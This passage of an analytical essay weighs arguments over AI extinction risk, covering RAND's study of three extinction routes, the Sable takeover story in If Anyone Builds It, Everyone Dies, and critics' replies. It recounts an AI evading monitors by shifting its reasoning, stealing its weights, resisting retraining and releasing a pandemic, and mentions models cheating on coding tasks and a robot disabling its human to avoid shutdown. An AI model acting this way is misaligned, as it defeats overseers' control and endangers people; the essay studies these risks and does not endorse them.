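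The commenter is right that the takeover in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies no longer relies on nanotechnology. In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they deliberately chose a takeover in which the AI doesn't need to build things with atomic precision, and that nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book's argument. The AI in their story has other means, including a pandemic. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the pandemic's several waves among the plot points that a video retelling simplified or cut. Yudkowsky and Soares do still think a superintelligence would most likely find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology. In another part of the supplement, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible story from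 the plausible ones.

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that the lower bounds from nanotechnology were "sufficient to carry the point". In 2025, he and Soares make the point with a different story and present nanotechnology as a guess about what would probably happen. The general claim was already in *AGI Ruin*, so they did not invent it to escape titotal's criticism, but they have changed the support for it. They are also more careful about the chemistry. They still compare the forces that fold proteins to static cling, but now mention that the chains themselves have covalent links.

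Collier wrote that "details matter" because different stories of AI takeover call for different research and policies, and this is true of the nanomachines too. If a superintelligence could quickly build its own industry from a few small components, safeguards would have to be in place before anyone switched it on. If it had to wait for people to build robot factories, governments could also limit how much of the economy ran without human workers.

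## The demand for a concrete route to extinction, and RAND's study of three routes

People have good reason to ask for an example of AI catastrophe, because nobody can check a claim without details. Wheatley complained that they then dismiss the example they get. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most people know roughly how a nuclear war would kill them, but the statement included no explanation of how AI would. Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, argued that year that anyone who speaks of extinction must spell out how it would happen.

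In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). An outsider can't examine such a figure without knowing which routes to extinction it covers and how likely each one is.

A critic can't reasonably demand a date or a company name, since such details only make the story less likely. But a threat model does need to explain how a misaligned system would start killing people, and Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that AI safety researchers tend to leave this step vague. They write that in one recent account of misaligned agents, the "operational mechanism" that would lead to large-scale damage "remains unspecified".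 They think such work shows only that a catastrophe is conceivable, which gives governments nothing to act on and a reason to wait for clearer signs.

Dubber and Lazar think AI could cause a catastrophe, and they offer their own route to one. In it, states build AI agents that carry out cyberattacks without human direction, aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies, and lose control of one. This doesn't require superintelligence, and governments could prepare for it, for example by keeping non-computerised backups for critical infrastructure. However, their conclusion is weaker than a claim about extinction, since they count the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami as a catastrophe. A smaller disaster is easier to describe concretely, so their success doesn't show that people who warn of extinction could have been equally specific.

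### Motte and bailey

Some critics suspect that the vagueness is a tactic, which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the motte-and-bailey in 2005. The arguer asserts a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when somebody objects, and returns to the bold claim once the objector has gone. The name comes from a type of medieval castle in which people withdrew from the bailey, a courtyard that was pleasant to live in but hard to defend, to the motte, a fortified mound, when attackers came.

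In debates about AI, the bold claim might be that a superintelligence built with present methods will kill everyone, and the modest claim that nobody can be sure of controlling something much smarter than people. Many sceptics would accept the modest claim, but evidence for it may barely support the bold one. Someone who has defended only the modest claim still has to argue for a policy that depends on the bold one, such as a worldwide halt to AI development.

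A defender who gives up a story and falls back on the core mechanism also retreats to a more general claim, which is legitimate if the mechanism alone supports the conclusion. One way to tell a legitimate retreat from a motte-and-bailey is to look at what the defender says after the argument. Suppose a defender concedes that nanomachines may be impossible. If they predict a slower takeover by ordinary robots from then on, they have changed a belief in response to criticism. If a week later they again predict that everyone will drop dead at the same moment, they have returned to the claim they gave up.

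Critics can also see this pattern where there is none. A critic who treats "AI doomers" as a single opponent may see a retreat when one person defends the bold claim and another defends only the modest one.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related accusation against Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argues that no evidence available before superintelligence could count against the book's theory. The three have a personal stake, since they founded Mechanize to automate work with AI and mention critics who say their work will destroy the world.

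Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for falsifiable predictions, meaning ones that some possible observation would contradict, about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand the superintelligence itself. They complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but practically no research on real AI systems.

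Yudkowsky and Soares list real cases in their online supplement, including a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They think these cases are what we should expect if training gives AI systems strange drives that mostly, but not always, make them helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings are recognisably human, and rare. They argue that the theory would "most naturally predict" AI systems plotting to kill everybody, but that people rarely, if ever, catch one doing so, even though millions use these systems every day in situations that their training didn't cover.

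Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's home-made cookies are part of a plot to poison the office, which is possible, but which nobody believes without specific evidence. The comparison depends on our long experience of coworkers, very few of whom poison anyone. We have no such experience of AI systems more capable than ourselves, so people rely on different assumptions.

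*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, which agrees with the charge of unfalsifiability, concludes that people's estimates largely reflect their starting assumptions. People who expect engineers to make AI safe by repeated testing, as they did with earlier technologies, want proof of danger, while those who think anything more powerful than humanity is dangerous by default want proof of safety. The philosopher John Hawthorne and two co-authors analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must reject at least one premise, so it's fair to ask sceptics which one they reject and why.

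The Mechanize essay argues both that no behaviour of today's systems could count against the theory and that their good behaviour does count against it. These complaints are hard to reconcile, because the first rules out the second. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the theory, as most people would read it, did predict worse behaviour, and that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted it when the behaviour turned out better. That repeats the motte-and-bailey charge, which one can test only by comparing what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote before language models appeared with what they write now.

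A short calculation shows what each side may claim about the evidence. Suppose a safety test catches misbehaviour in 30 percent of AI systems if the theory is true and in 10 percent if it is false, and a reader starts out thinking the theory as likely as not. If the system misbehaves, the probability of the theory rises to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 75 percent.

If the system behaves well, the probability falls to

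(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 44 percent.

With these invented figures, good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, but it is still evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that friendliness is "not very much evidence" without contradicting themselves, but they couldn't use the MechaHitler case as support and also say that good behaviour is no evidence.

Predicting what people already knew is also weak evidence for a theory. In the comments on the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader cites a 1998 paper about a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Researchers had seen AI systems exploit badly written rewards before MIRI existed. A better test would be a prediction that the Mechanize founders would bet against, for example that each new generation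 of models will resist correction more than the one before. They expect the opposite because they think language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI found and fixed problems.

According to *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, Barnett and Erdil also find it suspicious that people reach the same frightening conclusion by so many different arguments. They point out that economists, by contrast, give roughly the same reason for opposing tariffs. The response is that economists have vast amounts of data about tariffs, while the study of AI risk is young. Having many arguments strengthens a case if each would stand without the others, like the independent routes in the earlier model, but not if people chose the conclusion first and then looked for reasons.

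### Alien drives and theoretical arguments

Much of the Mechanize essay argues that AI systems are human-like and not alien. One commenter called this a red herring, because a human who became superintelligent would have preferences that other people don't share, and so would also be dangerous. Bostrom's version of the argument still works if we replace "alien" with "different from ours". Another commenter objected that this was a different argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject.

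Both commenters have a point. Alien drives are incidental to the general threat model, but Yudkowsky and Soares use them to explain why an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. If AI systems have roughly human motives, they may still be dangerous, but Yudkowsky and Soares would need another reason to be so confident that they are.

They also support that confidence by comparing training with evolution, which produced humans who like ice cream, a taste nobody could easily have predicted. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only the genome, which holds little information compared with the brain, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like upbringing, in which a child whose whole culture condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. One commenter replied that engineers have less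 control than the essay suggests, because they adjust all those connections with a simple scoring rule and a standard way of applying it, which together would easily fit into DNA. This exchange concerns the core mechanism, so changing the details of a story would not settle it.

One commenter replied instead that some arguments about future systems have to be theoretical. The commenter expects certain dangerous behaviours not to appear, or to be trivial to counter, until AI systems are very capable. If a person can already think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a much cleverer system might too. The commenter also complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial.

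Nobody should have to wait for a disaster before arguing that it could happen. An engineer can work out that a bridge will collapse under a certain load before anyone builds it, but only by relying on measurements of how strong steel is. An argument about superintelligence similarly needs premises about what training does to an AI system, and researchers can partly check those premises on existing systems.

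### Predicting the win without the moves

The usual answer to the demand for a concrete route is an analogy with chess. A person playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make, because anyone who could predict its moves would play as well as it does. Yudkowsky and others argue that we can similarly expect a superintelligence to defeat us even if we don't know how.

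titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, puts the estimated chance of beating Stockfish at 1 in 1.3 million, and suspects that the real chance is lower still. Estimates like this come from the Elo rating system, which gives each player a number based on past results. The expected score of the weaker player is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where d is the gap between the two ratings. A chance of 1 in 1.3 million corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 points. The calculation doesn't involve a single move, so it refutes anyone who thinks that predicting an outcome always requires predicting the steps.

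But we can trust this prediction because chess players and programs have played a huge number of rated games, whereas no superintelligence has ever fought humanity. Unlike the world, chess also has fixed and complete rules, a board that both players can see in full, and no way for one player to shut the other down during the game. Hanania's point that a program can't practise taking over the world applies here too.

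The two sides in chess also start with equal armies. titotal asked how many pieces Stockfish would have to give up before an ordinary player could beat it, and noted that a human can obviously win if the program has only its king. At some disadvantage, then, Stockfish's greater skill stops being enough. In a conflict with an AI, people would start with the armies, the power stations and the off switches, while the AI would have whatever access they had given it. Defenders can reply that the AI would gain resources before anybody noticed that a conflict had begun. That may be right, but it depends on how well an AI could hide, which we can't learn from chess.

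The analogy works better against people who think an AI would have to surpass humans at everything. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes drawn positions that Stockfish evaluates as winning for itself. Stockfish still beats every human, and an AI with serious weaknesses might likewise win a conflict.

To know whether a superintelligence could wipe out humanity, we need to know whether any way of doing so exists, because skill can't always secure a win. A careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, and a chess player with only a king and one bishop can't checkmate a lone king.

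### Three routes to extinction

Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, studied this question in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat" to humanity, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. A single convincing scenario would refute this. The researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

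The RAND researchers began with nuclear war. Nine countries together have a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, Vermeer writes, the explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Fires started in the places with the most fuel would still produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI might cause such a war: a government could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the people making those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. The researchers found "no plausible way" for any of these to lead to extinction.

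The researchers were less reassuring about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of eight billion, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main difficulty would be reaching communities that isolated themselves when the pandemic began. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

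On climate, Vermeer expects people would survive faster ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But industry can also make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's yearly production of plastic, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The threat exists with or without AI, though, and the researchers found it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

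The hypothesis narrowly survived. One route failed, one remained open, and one could kill everyone, although AI's part in it was uncertain. The subtitle of Vermeer's article, that "a little math" shows extinction "wouldn't be that easy", fits the nuclear calculation better than the other two. Sceptics use a motte and bailey of their own when they cite the study as proof that AI can't kill everyone, then retreat when challenged to the claim that nobody has conclusively shown it can.

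### What the three routes have in common

The researchers also identified four things that an AI would need on any of these routes:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and don't notice in time;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

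Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Showing that no AI could run without human maintainers would therefore be an objection to all three routes, and to any others that require an AI to do so. Only one route would be ruled out by proof that a particular pathogen could not spread.

A list of this kind also gives researchers things to observe before a catastrophe, unlike the theory that the Mechanize founders attacked. They can measure how well current systems deceive people, or how long a data centre runs without staff. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a similar list of things AI would have to become much better at, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. It cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Sceptics will have to change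 their estimate if later systems improve on every item, and defenders will have to change theirs if AI still can't do one of them after decades.

The fourth condition may be the hardest to meet. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps the arguments on both sides, records the view that superintelligence will probably arrive before AI can sustain itself without human infrastructure. If so, an AI that caused civilisation to collapse would lose its power supply and stop running, and some people would survive. Yudkowsky's nanomachines were supposed to solve this problem, but RAND's team did not examine nanotechnology, so its conclusions don't apply to his scenario.

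Studying three routes does not prove that there are no others. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied that the researchers had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three, and that they were trying to guess the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. A commenter answered that a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools, and that a critic of RAND should start by naming a strategy the study had missed. Another wrote, "You could have done with a concrete example."

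The routes may also be more dangerous in combination. The report notes that a pathogen would not need to be so lethal if nuclear weapons struck the places where people survived. If three disasters each killed 99% of people, independently of one another, only 8,000 of eight billion people would survive all three. The number would probably be higher, because an isolated village that escapes one disaster is more likely to escape the next. Still, showing that each disaster alone would fall short of extinction doesn't show that all three together would fall short.

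The Observatory offered one route of its own, starting with conquest. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had taken control in this way could exterminate people later, by any means and at any pace. The comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded. An AI would need some equivalent of those soldiers, so RAND's condition about physical systems still applies.

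But conquest would make two of the other conditions easier to meet. A defeated population could keep the power stations running while the AI built machines to replace it, and an AI already in charge would not need to hide what it was doing. Conquest might also remove the need for the AI to aim at extinction. The researchers argued that nobody could overheat the planet by accident, because the work would have to be kept secret from people who would stop it. If people could no longer stop it, an AI might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of its industry.

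*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also looks for causal conditions across several routes, but it doesn't require an explicit intention to do harm. It includes outcomes that RAND excluded, such as a permanent loss of human control, and treats humanity's capacity to recover as one factor in how bad the outcome is. RAND's researchers acknowledged that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so a scenario that fails their test because a few thousand people survive could still lead to extinction later.

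## The Sable story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares have published the kind of concrete example that the Observatory's commenter asked for. In three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe how an AI named Sable takes over the world. They explain in the book's online notes why they wrote the story as they did, so it is unusually easy to tell which details they would give up and which they would defend.

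SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the plot. In the near future, a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, which has a long-term memory, reasons in lists of numbers instead of words, and thinks better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic runs it overnight for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run AI) to work on hard mathematical problems. During the night, Sable's way of thinking changes so much that the company's monitoring software can no longer detect thoughts of escape. Sable realises that it could get more of what it wants without its constraints, and it arranges its work so that the next round of training will pass its plans on to later copies.

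Galvanic then sells Sable to other companies. The copies steal the file that defines the model, run it where nobody is watching, and gather money and human helpers. Sable wants to make itself smarter but holds back because retraining might change its goals. It sabotages rival AI projects and later causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and robots soon replace the missing workers. Sable doesn't understand itself well enough to improve itself safely until three years after leaving the laboratory. It then quickly becomes a superintelligence, invents molecular machines, and turns the Earth into machinery, boiling the oceans in the process.

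### What the authors would give up

In the note *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write". They say that each detail is another chance for the story to be wrong, and that their case rests on the arguments in Part I of the book. They also sketch three other openings. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces a more general kind of AI. In another, progress stalls for years before somebody finds a better algorithm. In the third, there is no breakthrough. AI spreads gradually through the economy and people patch its faults as they appear, until one ordinary day the AIs become able to push humanity aside if they work together. By offering this last opening, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the replacement test to their own story.

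Yudkowsky and Soares also chose to make Sable expand slowly. They write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, which would have taken the plot straight from the first night to superintelligence. They thought readers would find that less believable.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose to write the story with a single AI "in part because it's realistic". Elsewhere in the book, they say they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to act.

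The note *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that a reckless company would have made Sable's escape look too easy, and it expects the most reckless real companies to be worse than Galvanic. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* calls the carelessness of Galvanic and of humanity "one of the weakest points in the story". It says Galvanic could have noticed that Sable was scheming and declined to connect so many GPUs. It also accepts that a company willing to back off at the first few warnings could avoid killing everyone "with its own hands".

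The Sable story therefore depends on Galvanic failing to stop. If Galvanic did stop, the conclusion would require another company to carry on, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that one would. Building the system more carefully would not help, in their view. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they say they don't think any team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe.

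*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* calls the ending of the Sable story an "actual best guess" about what is physically possible, but adds that the exact technologies are speculative and that it doesn't matter how close Sable gets to the physical limits. A coda to the story offers only one real prediction, that humanity will lose to a superintelligence if companies and countries keep racing to build one.

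Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. Writing one may expose a hidden assumption, but by the conjunction rule, any detailed account of how humanity survives will also be improbable. Finding fault with one account therefore doesn't show that survival itself is improbable.

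### Reviews that fault the plot

The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) makes fun of Sable's giant laboratory-made cancer and of the AI researchers who are among its first victims. These jokes don't rebut anything in Part I. The reviewer also complains that the book's argument is poorly developed, a separate and more serious charge.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* (2025) that the book strings together many improbable events, such as an AI deciding to build biological weapons and the authorities failing to notice, which are very unlikely to all happen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the book repeatedly shows Sable trying several plans at once and keeping others in reserve.

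An example with invented numbers illustrates the strength of this reply. Suppose a takeover needs four steps, and Sable has one plan for each with a 30 percent chance of working. The chance that all four work is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent. If Sable has three independent plans for each step, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, and the chance of completing all four steps is about 19 percent. But this assumes that a failed plan doesn't reduce the chances of later ones. Marcus expects people to fight back after a failed attack, which would make the second and third plans less likely to work than the first.

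Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds the human characters implausible. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, yet Galvanic does no real safety testing, no meaningful regulation exists, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Kraus thinks people in a world with such capable AI would be more alert.

The plot answers part of this. Sable could prove the hypothesis but chooses not to because a proof would attract too much attention, so the outside world doesn't know how capable it is. Galvanic is harder to excuse, because it trained the system and could have tested it.

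### Reviews that fault a premise

Kraus also raises an objection that would apply even if the story had a different plot. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the AIs that people can safely study from the first one that could kill everybody. They compare relying on methods tested on the weaker systems to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus doesn't see why they expect such a sharp division. If each generation differs only a little from the last, engineers could use each one to help make the next one safe.

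Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), agrees with the point of the Sable story. She thinks people trying to outwit a superintelligence would be like five-year-olds planning a cookie raid. She objects to two premises that she says the book barely supports: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. She accepts the title but would bet against anyone building "it", because she expects the leading companies to end up with systems that are superhuman only in some respects.

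Changing Lanes' *Book Review* disputes the premise that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer republished it in 2026, the new introduction mentioned an Anthropic experiment that counted against this objection. Models that were told a negative grade would get a transcript's author "punished" gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time. When they were told a positive grade would bring the punishment, they gave one 3 percent of the time. The reviewer took this as a sign that models may be starting to have wants. A preference for sparing others is far from Sable's ambitions, but it is evidence about the disputed premise, which changing the story's plot could not provide.

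### Collier, Harms and the speed of progress

Collier argues that the book depends on fast takeoff, which gets only two sentences in its introduction. Without fast takeoff, she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. She adds that AI has so far improved along fairly predictable lines. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. After reading an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, and she disagreed.

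Max Harms answered Collier's review in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Harms is an alignment researcher at MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, so he is defending colleagues. He quotes the review as calling an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, "load-bearing for everything that follows". Harms denied this and pointed out that Sable doesn't undergo an intelligence explosion until it already controls the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares planned the story this way to show that their argument doesn't require one.

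Harms is right about the plot. In the comments, Collier agreed that she had chosen "the most extreme formulation" and that it was inaccurate. She maintained the narrower claim that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. She wrote that Sable wakes up overnight with a new ability and desire to escape, and takes over within months.

Another commenter replied that earlier versions of Sable had already thought about avoiding retraining but were not clever enough to succeed. The commenter compared Sable's three technical advances to those that separated GPT-5 from GPT-4: access to outside tools, training on problems with checkable answers, and training data written by other AIs. The commenter considered it normal for several large improvements to arrive together, but conceded that reality would probably be somewhat smoother than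 the story.

### The film

A film version is a practical test of whether the story needs those advances. AI in Context, the video channel of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retold it in 40 minutes and published a list of the changes. For brevity, the film leaves out Sable's long-term memory and the smaller and specialised versions it makes of itself. Other changes bring Sable closer to existing AI. It reasons in text instead of lists of numbers, runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind, and retrains itself directly instead of subtly influencing Galvanic's training. Sable still changes itself and becomes dangerous. The makers wanted to show that more capable versions of today's technology might be enough for this to happen.

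If their version is as believable as the book's, the new technology is incidental. But two of the replaced details mattered to the plot. In the book, the alarm fails because Sable's thoughts have drifted into a kind of language the monitors can't follow. An AI that reasons in English is easier to watch, so the film needs another reason for the monitors to fail. A commenter on Harms's post suggested that a model might develop a sense of humour and start using sarcasm, and a humourless monitor might still read the words correctly but miss what they now mean.

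The takeover also requires Sable's separate copies to cooperate. Collier asked why all the instances would stay loyal to the same plan throughout. Their loyalty is easier to explain if Sable is one mind spread over 200,000 chips than if it is a crowd of individuals.

### The replacement test under slow progress

To show that the argument survives without fast takeoff, Harms went through the book's claims as listed by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. The table applies the replacement test to each claim, assuming that AI improves steadily over several decades.

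| Claim in the book | If progress is slow |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible and will eventually arrive | Still follows, with a later date |
| AI minds are alien, and nobody knows how to give them human values | True of present methods, but researchers have longer to find better ones |
| Training an AI to be nice doesn't make it want what people want | Same as above |
| Nearly any AI will want power, because power helps with any goal | Still follows |
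| People get only one chance to align a superintelligence | Disputed |
| Extinction is nearly certain | Follows much less strongly |
| The world should halt large-scale AI development now | Needs further support |
| Governments should at least prepare to pause later | Still follows, and they have more time to do it |

Harms considers the first four claims independent of speed, which is fair. The danger doesn't depend on fast takeoff, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals is as much of a threat in 2070 as in 2030. Harms does acknowledge that people might learn to align AI before it becomes dangerous.

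### One chance, or many

Collier infers from gradual progress that people will get "more than one shot". Harms compares the situation to an asteroid that people have one chance to deflect. People may have decades of experience with spacecraft, but if the attempt fails, everybody dies. Practising on weaker AIs likewise teaches people something, but it doesn't give them a second attempt at the system that could take over.

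This shows that a single chance doesn't require a sudden jump, but not that the chance is a poor one. If engineers had already deflected nineteen smaller asteroids, they would still have one shot at this one, but most people wouldn't be very worried. Collier's real disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is over how much people can learn from the earlier attempts.

Harms gives a reason why we might learn less from them than she hopes. An AI that can't take over has no use for plans to take over, so the first dangerous system may also be the first to scheme seriously. The coffee-fetching robot shows how this could happen without any jump in ability. With a 5 percent chance of being switched off, the robot disables the human once doing so reduces its utility by less than 0.05. Suppose that reduction shrinks by 0.01 with each new model, from 0.085 to 0.045. The first four models leave the human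 alone and pass every test, but the fifth disables the human.

This partially answers Kraus's question about the clean break, but it assumes every model judges its prospects accurately. A model that overestimated its chances would act too early and give people a warning. Engineers can also set traps, as Galvanic does, by offering a model what looks like an easy chance to misbehave. The traps work only as long as the model can't tell them from real opportunities.

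A commenter on Harms's post doubted that there would be a decisive system. The commenter imagined genetically engineered people who become more capable with each generation and gradually take over the best jobs and most of the wealth, without anyone ever building "the superhuman". If AI develops in the same way, people can release imperfect systems, see what goes wrong and correct the next ones. Another commenter replied that control can be lost long before anyone notices a takeover. Much of the stock market's value now depends on AI investment, and people already use this as an argument against stopping, which they didn't do five years earlier.

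Slow progress may even increase the number of critical attempts. Suppose ten successive generations of AI are each powerful enough to take over, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of going fatally wrong. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If people learn enough from each success to halve the next generation's risk, that chance falls to about 19 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that slow progress helps much more if people learn from it.

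### From danger to near-certainty

Both of those totals fall well short of the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares claim. Collier would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high, but she objects to the claim that no plan can work. Her strongest point is that an AI's ability to take over depends on the world as well as on the AI. A system cleverer than any human expert might still fail because people had spent years preparing for it with the help of other AIs, or because its biological weapons needed slow experiments.

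A commenter, apparently Harms, replied to her and agreed that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain" that people will die if they build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares state their thesis about a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", so a defender could say that it doesn't cover better techniques. The commenter called this defense a motte and dismissed it, arguing that what matters is how good people will be at alignment when somebody builds superintelligence.

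That concession settles much of the dispute, because the longer the wait, the less we can infer from the failings of current techniques. Anyone who is nearly certain of extinction even if progress takes decades must also believe that alignment research will fall short that whole time. One commenter expects capabilities research to outpace safety research, but called this a "medium call", which is much weaker than the book's title. A fast takeoff would make the failure of alignment research easier to believe, because it would leave almost no time to learn.

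Mowshowitz offers a different substitute for a takeoff lasting days or months. He thinks the progress people call slow is still remarkably fast, so they will get many clear warnings but, in effect, only one chance. If he is right, near-certainty might still be justified, but it would depend on people ignoring the warnings, which is a claim about governments and companies more than about AI.

### Eight chips

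Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, as part of a worldwide halt to research that could lead to superintelligence. Eight of them cost over $200,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals, but companies train their leading models on tens of thousands of these chips.

Timing matters more to this conclusion than to any other. Piper doubts that governments will give up AI's benefits without proof that superintelligence is near and uncontrollable. She writes that waiting for that proof is too dangerous if a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but she found this the weakest part of the book. Transformer's *Book Review* (2025) likewise considers an immediate shutdown sensible if there may be no "warning shot". If progress were visible for decades, governments could prepare for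 a shutdown and then wait for clearer evidence, but this is safe only if they would recognise the evidence and act on it in time.

Collier traces the limit of eight chips to a belief that better code will make the amount of computing power largely irrelevant. Harms had never heard anyone seriously suggest that, and wrote that the argument doesn't depend on progress in algorithms either. Harms is right about the danger in general. But Sable needs 200,000 GPUs for its first night, and if dangerous AI always needed that many, a limit of 10,000 would be enough. A limit of eight makes more sense if the number needed is going to fall. If it halves every year, it drops from 200,000 to eight in about fifteen years, and if it falls tenfold every year, in less than four and a half. A low limit would also stop people from disguising a large cluster as many small ones, and that reason doesn't depend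 on better algorithms or fast takeoff.

Collier and Harms also disagree about the economic cost. Collier reports that mainstream AI safety organisations expect such policies to "tank the global economy". Harms answers that technology shares would fall but people would keep the AI tools they have. One commenter expected a market crash and perhaps a small recession. The higher the cost, the more the case for the policy depends on the book's confident version of the threat, not just on the claim that superintelligence is dangerous.

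### Kendiukhov's three propositions

Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false*, complains that critics conflate three propositions: that the book's arguments are sound, that its title is true, and that its policy is right. Somebody can reject most of the arguments and still believe the title, or doubt the title and still support the policy, since a modest chance of extinction may justify drastic precautions. Kendiukhov asks critics to explain why rejecting the arguments leads them to reject the title and the policy too. This is a reasonable request, and Collier's exchange with Harms would have been shorter if both had first separated the propositions.

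He also believes the book's title would still hold if more than 95 percent of its specific arguments were wrong. He reasons that humanity has to solve many hard, independent problems at once, under severe time pressure, and that failing at any one of them is enough for disaster.

Suppose there are 25 such problems, and people have a 90 percent chance of solving each. Their chance of solving all of them is 0.9²⁵, or about 7 percent, so disaster is about 93 percent likely. Now suppose that 24 of the 25 turn out not to be real problems. The risk falls to 10 percent. The book's title would then be justified only if the remaining problem were nearly impossible to solve, and that claim would need a very good argument.

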